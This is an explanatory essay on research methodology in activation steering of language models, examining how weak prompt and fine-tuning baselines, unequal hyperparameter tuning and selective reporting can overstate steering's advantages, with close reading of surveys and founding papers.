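# Weak baselines, unequal tuning and selective reporting in research on activation steering

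## What a steering paper compares, and where the comparison can tilt

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by editing its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, while it generates text. It leaves the model's weights and the user's request unchanged. Researchers have used it to make models more truthful, change their tone, and switch refusals on and off. The field is young and crowded. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, collected more than 130 papers on steering and closely related methods, over 100 of them less than a year old at the time.

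Many of these papers report that steering beats prompting (writing instructions) and fine-tuning (further training), the older ways of adapting a model. Critics reply that the older methods lost because researchers put too little effort into them, or that researchers selectively reported results that favored steering. To judge these criticisms, a reader needs to know what the methods do and how many decisions go into a single score.

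### Adding a vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a long list of numbers, called its activation, which every layer updates in turn. In *On representation steering*, Zhengxuan Wu (2025) describes a typical model as having seven billion parameters, 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. Each such list is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Steering relies on the finding that many concepts (a sentiment, a language, perhaps truthfulness) correspond at least roughly to directions in that space, so moving the point along a direction strengthens the concept in the output.

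The basic update is

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector, and α is the steering coefficient, which sets how far to move h along v. The remaining layers receive the new activation h′ in place of h. A negative α moves the activation away from the concept.

A popular way to get v is difference-in-means. The researcher runs the model on examples that show the concept and on examples that lack it, averages the activations in each group, and subtracts:

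v = (average with the concept) − (average without it)

Suppose a toy model has only two numbers per token and the aim is a cheerful tone. Two cheerful sentences give the activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average to (4, 2). Two flat sentences give (2, 1) and (0, 1), which average to (1, 1). Subtracting the flat average from the cheerful one gives v = (3, 1). A new request has the activation h = (1, 2) at the chosen layer. With α = 1 it moves to (4, 3), close to the cheerful examples. With α = 4 it moves to (13, 6), far from the activations of all four sentences, and a real model's text starts to become incoherent at that point. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that raising the coefficient steadily made answers less relevant to the instruction for every steering method they varied.

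Coefficients do not carry over directly from one paper to another, either. Wu and colleagues first rescale v to length one. The toy vector has a length of about 3.2, so the push that needs α = 1 above would need α of about 3.2 after rescaling. A researcher who borrows a coefficient without checking how the vector was scaled may run a method at the wrong strength.

Vectors can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has a direction that can serve as v. Researchers don't have to name a concept before training the SAE, but they must later work out which of many thousands of features matches it, usually from labels written by another language model. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor performance of SAEs in their tests to shallow labels.

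### Prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting changes only the input text. Fine-tuning changes the weights, the stored numbers that turn one layer's activations into the next layer's. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, picture a model's behaviour as a path through a landscape, where fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, prompting moves the starting point, and steering deflects the path.

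Full fine-tuning updates every weight on a set of example answers. It is expensive, and it can damage skills the model already had. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Where a layer used to compute Wx from its input x, it now computes

y = Wx + γBAx

where A and B are two thin matrices and γ is a scaling number. The thickness of A and B is the rank, r. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers; at rank 8, A and B together hold 65,536, or 0.4% of that. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model.

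### What each method leaves open

A researcher using a steering method must choose at least four settings: the layer, the coefficient, the token positions to edit, and the examples that produce the vector. The edit can apply to every token, for example, or only to those in the prompt. Wehner and colleagues recommend building the vector from matched pairs of examples that differ only in the concept. They also warn that researchers who use multiple-choice pairs must shuffle the answer letters, because otherwise the vector may encode the difference between "A" and "B" along with the intended behaviour.

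The best layer and coefficient vary a good deal. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of steering for safety, lists the settings its search selected for each model. On one hallucination test, a difference-in-means method did best at layer 7 with a coefficient of −1 in a model of 1.5 billion parameters, and at layer 25 with a coefficient of 3 in a model twice the size from the same family. Researchers therefore search for good settings. The procedure in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tries coefficients from 1 to 5 at two layers, keeps the combination that expresses the trait most strongly while coherence stays at 75 or above, and then tries steps of 0.1 around it, for a total of about twenty combinations per vector. *AmbiSteer* (2026) fixes its layers once and then tunes the coefficient separately for each model, dataset and type of vector.

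Tuning improves a method's score, sometimes by a lot. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), choosing settings separately for each concept raised the method's score on the AxBench benchmark by 0.14 to 0.19 points over one shared configuration. The fully tuned method led the best rival steering method by 0.28 to 0.32 points, so per-concept tuning accounted for roughly half of the lead.

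Prompting also involves choices about wording, which worked examples to include and in what order, and whether to put the prompt in a standing system message or just before the user's request. Researchers disagree about how much these choices matter. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites work in which formatting alone moved scores by up to 76 points on some tasks. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and traced much of the variation to rigid scoring that marked correct answers wrong when they were phrased differently. The variation shrank substantially when an LLM judge, a language model that scores outputs, was used instead. Steering papers often use such judges, so small changes in phrasing may matter less there than in the work that found the 76-point change. But this finding concerns paraphrases, so it is weak evidence about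 how much a fuller description of the concept or good examples would improve a prompt.

For fine-tuning, the researcher picks the training data, the learning rate (how large a step each update takes), the number of steps and, with LoRA, the rank. The learning rate alone can determine which method scores higher. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) compared plain LoRA with its proposed improvements on school mathematics problems. At one very low learning rate, a variant called LoRA-GA scored 64.06 against 52.82 for plain LoRA. But across the whole range of rates, plain LoRA's best score was higher than that of most variants. In *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), Lee, Ko and colleagues tuned nine variants properly and found that all of them, at their best, were within 1–2% of plain LoRA. Of the 64 earlier papers they examined, 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate.

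Identical settings don't guarantee a fair test, because a setting can suit one method and severely weaken another. The same concern applies to *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), which restricts LoRA to rank 1 "for a controlled comparison" with steering. This is a reasonable way to compare methods of equal size, but it doesn't show which method would work better for a practitioner, who can choose a higher rank.

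### From no prompt to a searched prompt

"Prompting" in a results table can mean anything from adding no instruction to running an automated prompt search. *RealControlBench* (2026) includes the weakest version, the model with no added instruction, under the name "No Steering", next to a version that states the target behaviour as an instruction. A comparison with the untouched model can show only that steering has some effect.

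A one-line instruction is the next stronger baseline. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), a study of 50 behaviours, the prompt is "You are" followed by a description of the persona. An instruction written by another model is stronger still. Wu and colleagues give a language model the concept and ask for a prompt that will bring it into every answer, even where it seems out of place, with examples if useful. They stress that this is "not a zero-shot prompting baseline", which would be a bare request without examples. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) tests both a fixed instruction and a model-written one, so readers can see how much the result depends on which is used.

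A more elaborate prompt includes worked examples, which are a few requests paired with the kind of answer the researcher wants. The most elaborate approach is to have software search for the prompt. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) describes two such tools. MIPROv2 proposes rewritten instructions and sets of examples together, and uses a statistical model to predict which candidates are promising, so it doesn't have to test them all. GEPA improves prompts through rounds of reflection and revision. Both tools keep the prompts that score best on development data, which is also how careful steering researchers choose a layer and coefficient.

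The scale ranks prompts by the effort behind them, but more effort does not always raise the score. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), the nine-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model scored 3.10 with a prompt without examples and 3.12 with a prompt that had three. The untouched model scored 0.81, and steering with difference-in-means scored 1.98. A paper that compared steering only with the untouched model could have reported a success, even though a plain prompt scored much higher.

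### Three ways to tilt the result

A baseline is the method that a new method has to beat. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) studied the choice of baselines in machine-learning papers on fluid equations. They define a weak baseline as one whose performance the comparison underestimates. In steering research, this is usually a prompt or fine-tuned model that is worse than a competent user would produce. A strong baseline is competently designed and gets about as much search effort as the new method. By the standard in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it should get at least as much care and computing power.

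Tuning asymmetry means that a researcher searches many settings for one method but fixes the rival's settings or barely searches them. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, warns that this can make baselines weak. Selective reporting happens after the experiments, when researchers show the concepts, layers, models or averages that favour a method and leave out the rest.

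This invented example shows each fault separately. Researchers test steering and prompting on three behaviours. Each figure is the percentage of answers that show the behaviour and still address the question. "Best of 20" means that the researchers tried 20 versions on development questions, kept the best, and scored it on a held-out set of test questions that they had not used to choose any setting.

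| Method | Cheerful tone | Mentions the sea | Admits doubt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, best of 20 settings | 78 | 54 | 36 | 56 |
| One-line instruction, best of 20 wordings | 58 | 54 | 44 | 52 |
| Model-written prompt, first draft | 60 | 56 | 46 | 54 |
| Model-written prompt, best of 20 drafts | 70 | 68 | 60 | 66 |

When a paper uses a competent prompt, searches equally on both sides and reports every behaviour, prompting beats steering by 66 to 56. If its only fault is a weak baseline, so that it compares steering with the one-line instruction but still gives each side 20 tries, steering wins by 56 to 52. If its only fault is unequal tuning, so that it uses the first draft of a model-written prompt but gives steering 20 tries, steering wins by 56 to 54. If it runs the fair comparison but selectively reports only the cheerful column, steering leads by 78 to 70. Combining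 the one-line instruction with the cheerful column turns steering's 10-point loss into a 20-point win.

*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) points out that most steering papers report scores after picking the best strength for each concept, which can hide how badly a method does when the strength is slightly off. The same paper copies the scores of competing methods from earlier publications, each with its own evaluation protocol. This is a common shortcut, but it makes it impossible to tell whether every method received equal effort. Averages also hide how much results vary, and *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeats earlier advice to publish the variance along with the mean.

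These biases can arise without any intent to mislead. When a new method scores badly on its first run, its inventor suspects a mistake, checks the code, changes the layer and tries again. A bad baseline score doesn't prompt the same checks because it looks normal. Money can also limit the comparison. Wu and colleagues, for example, could afford full fine-tuning on only 20 of their 500 concepts. The comparison can also favor prompting, if a researcher refines the prompts but tests steering at only one coefficient.

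McGreivy and Hakim attribute the problem to good intentions as well as bad incentives. Researchers who hope to find uses for a technique lose interest in the cases where it fails, and journals and conferences reward positive results. In research on machine learning for fluid equations, they found 76 papers whose method was faster or needed less computation than the standard one, and 80% of these said so in the abstract. They also sampled 60 papers that used a technique known to be slower than the standard methods, and only 8% of these mentioned the comparison in the abstract. McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence of biased reporting, not proof. Steering language models is a very different field, but its researchers have much the same freedom to choose which experiments to run and which results to report.

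## What surveys of the literature found

In their survey, Wehner and colleagues gathered papers that compare steering with prompting and fine-tuning and counted which method won. Steering won nearly three quarters of the comparisons. The count is broad, but any weak baselines or selective reporting in the original papers would affect it.

### How the count worked

Wehner and colleagues searched in September 2024 for papers published by the end of August. They added many newer papers without aiming for completeness, but their statistics cover 87 papers from before the cut-off. To qualify, a paper had to find a representation of a concept inside an already trained language model and change the model's behaviour through its internal representations. Wehner and colleagues call this representation engineering, which is a wider category than activation steering because some of its methods edit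 the weights to shift the activations.

The authors used a language model to help extract facts, but they read every paper themselves and confirmed the model's answers. For each paper, they recorded whether it compared representation engineering with another kind of method, and which did better. Their published list of questions does not cover how each paper's researchers wrote the competing prompt or how many settings they tried for it.

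The survey counted each paper once for each type of rival method. If a paper covered several tasks, the survey averaged the results across them. If it tested several rivals of the same type, such as three different prompts, the survey used the one that performed best. This is fair to prompting, but the comparison is still weak if the best prompt was a single vague sentence. Where a paper also measured general capabilities, the survey recorded which method preserved them better.

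The table shows how many papers found that steering, in the survey's broad sense, did better than, the same as, or worse than the method it was compared with. Decoding methods adjust the next-token probabilities just before the model picks a token.

| Rival | Control of behaviour (better / equal / worse) | Capabilities preserved (better / equal / worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 18 / 0 / 7 | 4 / 1 / 2 |
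| Fine-tuning | 18 / 3 / 5 | 8 / 2 / 1 |
| Decoding methods | 5 / 0 / 2 | 3 / 0 / 0 |

These numbers don't quite match the survey's text. The control figures add up to 25 papers for prompting and 26 for fine-tuning, while the text gives 24 and 25. The percentages in the text fit the smaller totals, since 18 of 24 is 75% and 18 of 25 is 72%. If the 18 wins are right in both places, the table has one extra loss against prompting and one extra tie with fine-tuning, which doesn't change the overall result.

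### Why the count cannot settle the question

Wehner and colleagues warn that most of the comparisons come from papers about representation engineering, which biases the results in its favour. Of the 87 papers in their survey, 60 mainly aimed to improve the methods, 22 mainly applied them to a problem, and only three set out to evaluate them.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for steering's 18 wins and 7 losses against prompting, since a fair coin gives a split at least that lopsided only about 4% of the time. But selective publication could easily produce it. If 100 teams compare steering with prompting, steering wins for half of them, and all 50 winning teams but only 20 of the losing teams publish the comparison, then steering wins in 71% of the published papers, almost the same share as in the table. Losing comparisons would only have to be published about 40% as often as winning ones.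 For fine-tuning, leaving out the ties, the figure is 28%. Nobody knows the real rates for steering research, so this calculation shows only that the count is compatible with steering having no advantage.

A team can also publish its steering method and leave out the result if prompting did better. Only about 25 papers compared steering with prompting. Some of the other teams may have had good reasons not to. For example, prompting is not an obvious rival to steering in a study of how a model represents a concept.

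The choice of models may also have hurt prompting's results. Of the 229 experiments in the survey, 164 used models that had not gone through RLHF, a form of training that uses human feedback to make a model's answers more helpful. Models without it often follow instructions less reliably, which can make prompting less effective. The survey doesn't break this figure down by type of comparison, so it is unclear how many of the 18 wins over prompting came from such models.

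Counting papers also ignores the size of each result. A one-point win on a single small model cancels a 20-point loss across hundreds of concepts. Prompting came out ahead in AxBench, which the survey describes as a thorough comparison. AxBench would add only one loss for steering to the table, despite covering 500 concepts. Averaging within papers causes a similar problem. If steering gains 30 points on one task and loses 5 on each of three others, its average gain is 3.75 points and the paper counts as a win, even though prompting was better on three of the four tasks.

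The fine-tuning result also depends on where the survey draws the line between representation engineering and fine-tuning. Wehner and colleagues counted ReFT and BiPO as representation engineering, while acknowledging that both are close to fine-tuning. ReFT trains a small edit to the activations on example answers, much as LoRA trains a small addition to the weights. BiPO trains a steering vector on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When such a method beats LoRA, the result is good evidence for editing activations, but little evidence about the low-compute difference-in-means vectors that many people mean by steering.

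Steering outperformed fine-tuning in every comparison that used fewer than 500 examples, which the survey describes as a light indication that steering needs less data. That would help someone who has only 200 examples, but someone with 10,000 has less reason to rely on this result, because most of the papers used between 100 and 1,000 examples to build their steering methods.

There is even less evidence on side effects. The survey states that steering often harms general capabilities less than prompting does, but it bases this on seven papers. Four favoured steering, two favoured prompting and one found a tie. The evidence that steering does less harm than fine-tuning is stronger, with eight papers favouring steering, one favouring fine-tuning and two finding a tie.

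Despite their warning, Wehner and colleagues conclude in a summary box that representation engineering "offers more effective control at a lower decrease of capabilities" than all three rivals. In their abstract, they write only that it "may" be more effective. The count supports a narrower claim, that steering usually beat the prompts and fine-tuned models it was tested against in papers published up to August 2024, mostly by people working on these methods. Seven losses to prompting were published, so not every bad result was filtered out. But Wehner and colleagues did not assess how good the losing prompts were, which is the main point in dispute.

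### Missing failures

In their survey, Wehner and colleagues also counted successful and failed experiments for the seven concepts that researchers had steered most often. They found 83 successes and two failures. Truthfulness had 17 successes and one failure, refusal had 10 and one, and harmfulness, toxicity, fairness, sentiment and privacy had no failures. Success meant a significant improvement over the unsteered model, the weakest baseline available.

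The survey advises reading this record critically, because researchers are less likely to publish failed experiments. It calls the wider problem survivorship bias: papers that propose a method rarely show the concepts or situations where it doesn't work, while more neutral investigations, such as a re-test by Tan and colleagues, often find such cases. For example, the survey cites three papers that controlled sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, and two that failed to reproduce the effect.

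There is also a theoretical reason to expect more failures than the literature shows. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025), a second survey of the field, discusses two versions of the idea that models store concepts as directions. In the strong version every concept has a direction, and in the weak version only some do. The survey finds much more support for the weak version. If the weak version is right, adding a fixed vector should work well for some concepts and badly for others, so researchers can greatly influence their results by choosing which concepts to show. The survey adds that, without linear directions, there may be no settings that work across many problems.

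The 83 successes may still be real. The seven concepts may be among those with a usable direction, and Wehner and colleagues think representation engineering is well suited to them. They also note that influential early papers used these concepts and later researchers followed. The successes are therefore good evidence that steering works for these concepts, but poor evidence that it will work for others a practitioner might want to steer. Bartoszcze and colleagues describe the field's techniques as having "high empirical validation", but techniques that often fail can also appear well validated when researchers don't report the failures.

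### When steering loses, test a combination

Four papers in the survey combined steering with another method, such as prompting, and all four found that the combination gave better control than either method alone. Wehner and colleagues present this as a great advantage of representation engineering. They also observe that researchers typically try combinations when steering has failed to beat the baseline by itself. In at least two of the four papers, both on truthfulness, prompting had outperformed steering.

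The combined results may well be real, and they matter to anyone who can use both methods. The problem is that researchers can decide whether to test the combination after seeing how the vector compares with the prompt. A team whose vector beats the prompt can report that and stop, while a team whose vector loses can add it to the prompt and report that the combination did best. Both papers then report a success for steering, and a reader who skims the abstracts won't notice that one found steering better than prompting and the other found only that it helps when added to a prompt.

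Combining a prompt with steering can also have an unfair advantage over the prompt alone. The combination adds a layer and a coefficient to tune, and a coefficient of zero is the same as using the prompt alone, so the best combination can never score below the prompt on the examples used for tuning.

### What papers leave out, and what the survey recommends

Only 35% of the papers reported how steering changed the model's capabilities. This omission is serious because steering generally does some damage. A likely reason, given by Bartoszcze and colleagues, is that a model seems to represent more features than its activations have dimensions, so the directions overlap and a push along one can disturb others. A paper that measures only the target behaviour will miss this damage and can make a high coefficient look better than it is.

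Wehner and colleagues found several other weaknesses in how researchers test these methods:

- Many papers report only an average effect. The authors want the whole distribution, because a vector that works on average can still push some inputs the wrong way.
- New methods often compete only against early steering methods that others have already surpassed. If ten papers each beat the same old method, nobody learns which of the ten is best.
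- Most papers test on data similar to the data that produced the vector, which makes the results too optimistic. Vectors become less effective when, for example, the system prompt changes.
- Nine of the ten most popular models had between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and eight belonged to the Llama family or derived from it. Only one paper steered a leading proprietary model.
- Small changes in settings can cause large drops in performance.

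They therefore recommend that researchers publish null results, report variance and changes in capabilities, compare with the current best method, and test on unfamiliar data and on models of several sizes. They also call for a shared benchmark that shows the effect of different steering strengths and tests known weaknesses.

The list omits an important recommendation, that researchers should put as much effort into the rival prompt or fine-tuned model as into their own method. A paper could follow every recommendation on the list, beat the best existing steering method, and still compare its method with a one-line prompt that nobody had tried to improve.

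No one appears to have repeated the paper-by-paper count since, so there are no comparable figures to show whether reporting has improved. More recent criticism has focused on the benchmarks. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* finds that each existing benchmark measures only part of the problem. AxBench checks for side effects only on fluency and on whether the answer follows the instruction. FaithSteer-BENCH, which tests whether steering would hold up in deployment, runs each method at a single strength and leaves out side effects on safety and language quality. These gaps can change which method ranks best. Some steering methods beat prompting on existing benchmarks, but when *Does Steering Break Your Model?* measured a wider range of side effects, no steering method controlled behaviour better than the paper's model-written prompt without doing more damage overall.

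## Which baselines the founding papers used

Wehner and colleagues counted how often steering won, but they did not evaluate the prompts and fine-tuned models it beat. Readers can do this for the field's five founding papers, four from 2023 and one from 2024, by checking their tables and appendices. The models tested are now old and mostly small, so the scores are weak evidence of how the methods compare today. But the papers show where the dispute about baselines began, and their evidence is mixed. Three of the four papers from 2023 include tables in which an older method beat steering on at least one test.

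### The competing prompts

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model more truthful. Their method, ITI, edits the outputs of attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information between tokens. They trained a small classifier on each head to tell true answers from false ones, picked the 48 heads with the most accurate classifiers, and shifted those heads' outputs along a difference-in-means vector. They tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by replying "I have no comment" to everything.

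Even the unsteered model had a reasonable prompt, with an instruction to avoid common myths and six worked examples on unrelated trivia. The few-shot prompt added example questions and answers from TruthfulQA. The unsteered model scored 30.5%, ITI 43.5%, the few-shot prompt 49.5%, and the few-shot prompt with ITI 51.4%. The few-shot prompt therefore beat ITI by six points, and combining them raised the score by about two more.

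The abstract highlights a different result, a rise from 32.5% to 65.1% on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Li and colleagues give no few-shot score for Alpaca, so it is unclear how much of that gain a better prompt would have achieved. They conclude that ITI brings a significant boost "over current methods", although their own few-shot prompt had scored higher than ITI.

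In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) made the most direct comparison between steering and instructions. (Many later papers cite this work under the first author's earlier name, Rimsky.) Their method, CAA, uses pairs of multiple-choice questions that differ only in the answer letter at the end, and takes the difference between the mean activations for the two sets. They tested seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The baseline was a system prompt of about a sentence, such as "You are myopic and only care about immediate short-term reward." They tried several system prompts and dropped few-shot prompts after these did worse in early experiments.

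On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the vector alone raised the probability of the target answer more than the prompt alone for four of the seven behaviours, and the prompt did better for the other three. Using both gave the highest score for five. Averaged over all seven, steering leads by 0.68 to 0.66. That lead is due to the hallucination prompt, "You hallucinate a lot", which left the model's hallucination score at 0.52, slightly below the 0.54 it had with no prompt. Without that behaviour, prompting leads by 0.68 to 0.66. The experiment is good evidence that a vector can add to a short prompt, but it doesn't show that either method is better alone.

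The prompting result for activation addition is harder to interpret. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built vectors from a single pair of prompts, for example by subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". They later revised the paper and added newer models. In their toxicity test, where lower is better, the steered OPT model scored 0.112, the unsteered model 0.134 and the prompted model 0.200. The prompt was a very weak baseline because it made the output more toxic than using no prompt. OPT was not trained to follow instructions, which may partly explain why the prompt failed.

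Turner and colleagues did not run that prompt themselves but took its score from an earlier paper by Pei and colleagues. They disclose that the two teams generated text differently. Turner's team restricted each step to the most likely tokens and penalised repetition, while the earlier team did neither. The teams also used different models to score fluency. Much of the fluency gap in the table, 13.8 for steering against 54.3 for prompting (lower is better), may therefore come from these differences.

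In a second prompting test, reported in an appendix, Turner and colleagues put the word "weddings" before each sentence and measured how well the model predicted the text. The prompt and the vector helped about equally on sentences about weddings, but the prompt hurt predictions on other sentences and the vector did not. This was a sensible way to check whether steering is just a hidden form of prompting, but it is weak evidence of what a carefully written prompt can do.

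Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, also used the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. They report that asking the model directly to be more truthful was ineffective, but give no score for it alongside their steering results. Their best technique ran the model twice on every question, once with "Give a truthful answer" and once with "Give an untruthful answer", and steered along the difference between the two sets of activations. This raised the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter chat model from 35.9% to 54.0%, but took more than three times as much computation. A score for the truthful instruction alone would have shown how much the steering step contributed. Zou and colleagues did improve one of the methods they compared against, replacing the original version of activation addition with a variant they found worked better.

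### The fine-tuned models

Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter chat model on the same questions that produced their vectors. They made one pass through the data at a fixed learning rate and say they did not optimise these settings. The fine-tuned model still did better than steering on six of the seven behaviours in the multiple-choice test, and on five when GPT-4 rated open-ended answers. In the abstract they describe CAA as effective "over and on top of" fine-tuning and system prompts. For fine-tuning, their evidence mainly supports "on top of", because adding the vector to a fine-tuned model pushed three of the seven behaviours further in both directions in open-ended answers. They acknowledge that better fine-tuning might shrink this extra effect.

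Li and colleagues updated all the weights of their model, citing earlier work in which this set an upper limit for kinds of fine-tuning that need fewer resources. When they trained only on TruthfulQA answers, the model drifted far from its original behaviour, so they alternated these answers with ordinary web text. The fine-tuned model scored 36.1%, below both ITI and the few-shot prompt. They describe a search over the strength of ITI and the number of heads, but no similar search for fine-tuning. The alternating schedule shows some care with the baseline, but another learning rate might still have closed the gap.

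Turner and colleagues left out fine-tuning because they wanted to study lighter methods. The honesty table in Zou and colleagues also has no ordinary fine-tuned model. It includes their own method, LoRRA, which trains LoRA-style additions to the weights until the activations move in the desired direction. On the 13-billion-parameter model, LoRRA reached 47.5%, compared with 42.4% from adding a fixed vector.

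In 2024 a fifth paper, *ReFT* (2024), introduced representation fine-tuning, the trained activation edits that Wehner and colleagues acknowledged were close to fine-tuning. In the best-known version, LoReFT, the edit has the form

h′ = h + Rᵀ(t − Rh)

R picks out a few directions in activation space, so Rh is the activation's position along them. A trained function computes the target position t from the activation, and Rᵀ converts the difference t − Rh into a change to the full activation. This change can vary with the input, whereas adding a fixed vector changes the activation by the same amount for every input. *HEFT* (2025), a later paper that combines ReFT with LoRA, describes ReFT as a bet that editing activations is more powerful and efficient than updating weights.

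The natural baselines for ReFT are LoRA and other lightweight fine-tuning methods, so a fair test requires a proper learning-rate search for each method.

### Settings, examples and error bars

The four papers from 2023 differ most in how they kept test questions apart from tuning. Li and colleagues used two-fold cross-validation for most results. They chose heads and computed directions on one half of the questions, tested on the other half, and then swapped the halves, so no direction was tested on questions used to find it. They also applied the same vectors and settings to three other question sets without retuning, and accuracy rose by 1.5 to 4.7 points.

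Zou and colleagues showed how much choosing a layer by its test results can raise a score. In one experiment, they used a vector only to judge which answer was true, without steering the model. With one set of examples, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 54.2% when they chose the layer on separate validation examples and 64.2% when they used the layer that did best on the test. They put the lower figure in their main table and the higher one in an appendix.

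Panickssery and colleagues built their vectors from separate questions, but they compared all the layers on the same 50 test questions per behaviour that they used to report results. Those questions were therefore not fully held out. This probably gave steering only a small advantage, because nearby layers gave similar results and they used one layer for all seven behaviours. When they compared steering with system prompts, they even used layer 13 of the larger model, although their search had usually found layer 14 or 15 to be best.

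Turner and colleagues searched over layers and coefficients, and say their record of the search is incomplete. They are unusually open about how they picked examples. For each demonstration, they generated three completions and printed the most compelling one. They left out one of twelve vectors because its first completions were unimpressive, and included a table of vectors that failed. They also report that the anger vector and two others did not work on a larger LLaMA model.

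The claim that steering was best at turning negative reviews positive needs more caution. Steering succeeded 66.9% of the time on LLaMA-3. On OPT, the only model on which both steering and the rival decoding method PREADD were tested, steering succeeded 56.4% of the time and PREADD 62.4%, though PREADD's text was much less fluent under its own sampling settings. PREADD and a second decoding method both scored higher than steering at turning positive reviews negative.

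The founding papers reported error bars inconsistently. Turner and colleagues repeated their toxicity test on five random samples and gave p-values, but their statistical test treated the borrowed scores as exact. Li and colleagues published standard deviations for ITI and the unsteered model but not for the few-shot prompt or the fine-tuned model. The value for ITI, 0.0495, is ambiguous. It could be a fraction, meaning five points, which is nearly as large as the gap between ITI and prompting, or a percentage, which would make it negligible. Panickssery and colleagues gave no error bars. With 50 questions, the standard error of each average could be as high as seven points, so a difference such as the one between 0.83 and 0.79 on corrigibility could be due to chance. Later re-tests of CAA examined this variation directly.

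The table summarises the four papers from 2023.

| Paper | Prompt baseline | Fine-tuning baseline | How the authors chose settings | Concepts and layers shown | Error bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (ITI) | Few-shot examples from the same benchmark | All weights, with no search described | Search on a small sample, then cross-validation | Truthfulness, with classifier accuracy for every head | For ITI, not for the prompt or fine-tuning |
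| Turner and colleagues (activation addition) | Score borrowed from another paper, plus a one-word prompt | None, by choice | Search over layers and coefficients, incompletely recorded | Sentiment, toxicity and topics, with a layer sweep for weddings | p-values, with borrowed scores treated as exact |
| Zou and colleagues (representation engineering) | Described as ineffective, without a score | None in the honesty table | Layers for reading truthfulness chosen on validation examples | Honesty and eight other areas | For reading truthfulness, not in the honesty-steering table |
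| Panickssery and colleagues (CAA) | Short system prompts, after trying several | Fixed settings, not optimised | Layers compared on the test questions | Seven behaviours, all layers | None |

### Greenblatt's objections

In online comments on this early work, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accepted that steering sometimes worked well, but questioned what the comparisons had established. He thought steering could beat naive few-shot prompting, especially when the examples don't make clear which feature the model should copy, but it was unknown how steering would compare with a carefully written prompt. He suggested, but had not tested, a prompt that shows the model responses labelled good and bad, giving it the same kind of contrast that produces a steering vector. He also granted that steering might work better when little effort is spent, because elaborate prompts are tedious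 to write.

A second objection was that researchers had not said exactly what problem they were solving or which tools a competing method could use. If the goal is the highest possible score and data are plentiful, the right baseline is a model trained on many good answers and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for high scores. Greenblatt doubted that steering would add much to such a model. If the goal is to avoid processing a long prompt every time, a developer can train the model to behave as though the prompt were there. If the goal is to change open-ended answers, it is odd to fine-tune the baseline on multiple-choice questions, as Panickssery and colleagues did, rather than directly on open-ended answers.

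Greenblatt also warned against confusing sample efficiency (how much a method gains from a few examples) with generalisation (how well it carries over to unfamiliar situations). Suppose that after training on 40 multiple-choice questions, steering scores 60 on open-ended questions and fine-tuning scores 45. If fine-tuning reaches 75 with 4,000 training questions while steering stays near 60, the first result showed only that fine-tuning needed more data, not that steering generalised better. To test generalisation separately, researchers could give both methods enough data to do equally well on familiar questions, then compare them on unfamiliar ones. Greenblatt had seen no convincing evidence that steering generalised better.

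The sycophancy result in CAA involves a closely related mistake. Panickssery and colleagues found that steering for sycophancy carried over to open-ended answers but fine-tuning did not, and they describe this as a failure of fine-tuning to generalise. But their appendix shows that the model fine-tuned to be sycophantic chose the sycophantic answer on only 44% of the multiple-choice test questions, less than the 50% expected from guessing. The model had not learned the behaviour even in the multiple-choice format, so there was little to generalise. The team had 1,000 training examples for this behaviour, so the problem may have been the learning rate or another setting, which a search might have fixed.

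### How the authors defended their comparisons

Most of the answers to these objections come from the papers, not from direct replies to Greenblatt. Panickssery and colleagues concede that more effort might produce better prompts, but argue that this favours CAA, which "does not require manual prompt optimization". The argument has some force for a developer who already has suitable data. But CAA needed between 290 and 1,000 question pairs per behaviour, a comparison of layers and a choice of coefficient, while each system prompt took a sentence or two. CAA replaces the work of optimizing prompts with this other work, and a fair comparison would count both.

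Turner and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that activation addition takes little effort. It needs only two short prompts and no training, and they found most of their example pairs within minutes. They agree that fine-tuning is better understood and more flexible, and doubt that steering can teach a model a new skill. When early readers asked how the method compared with task arithmetic, which adds or subtracts the weight changes produced by fine-tuning, the team replied that task arithmetic requires fine-tuning and their method does not. One of those readers then asked whether activation addition performed worse, which only a direct test could settle.

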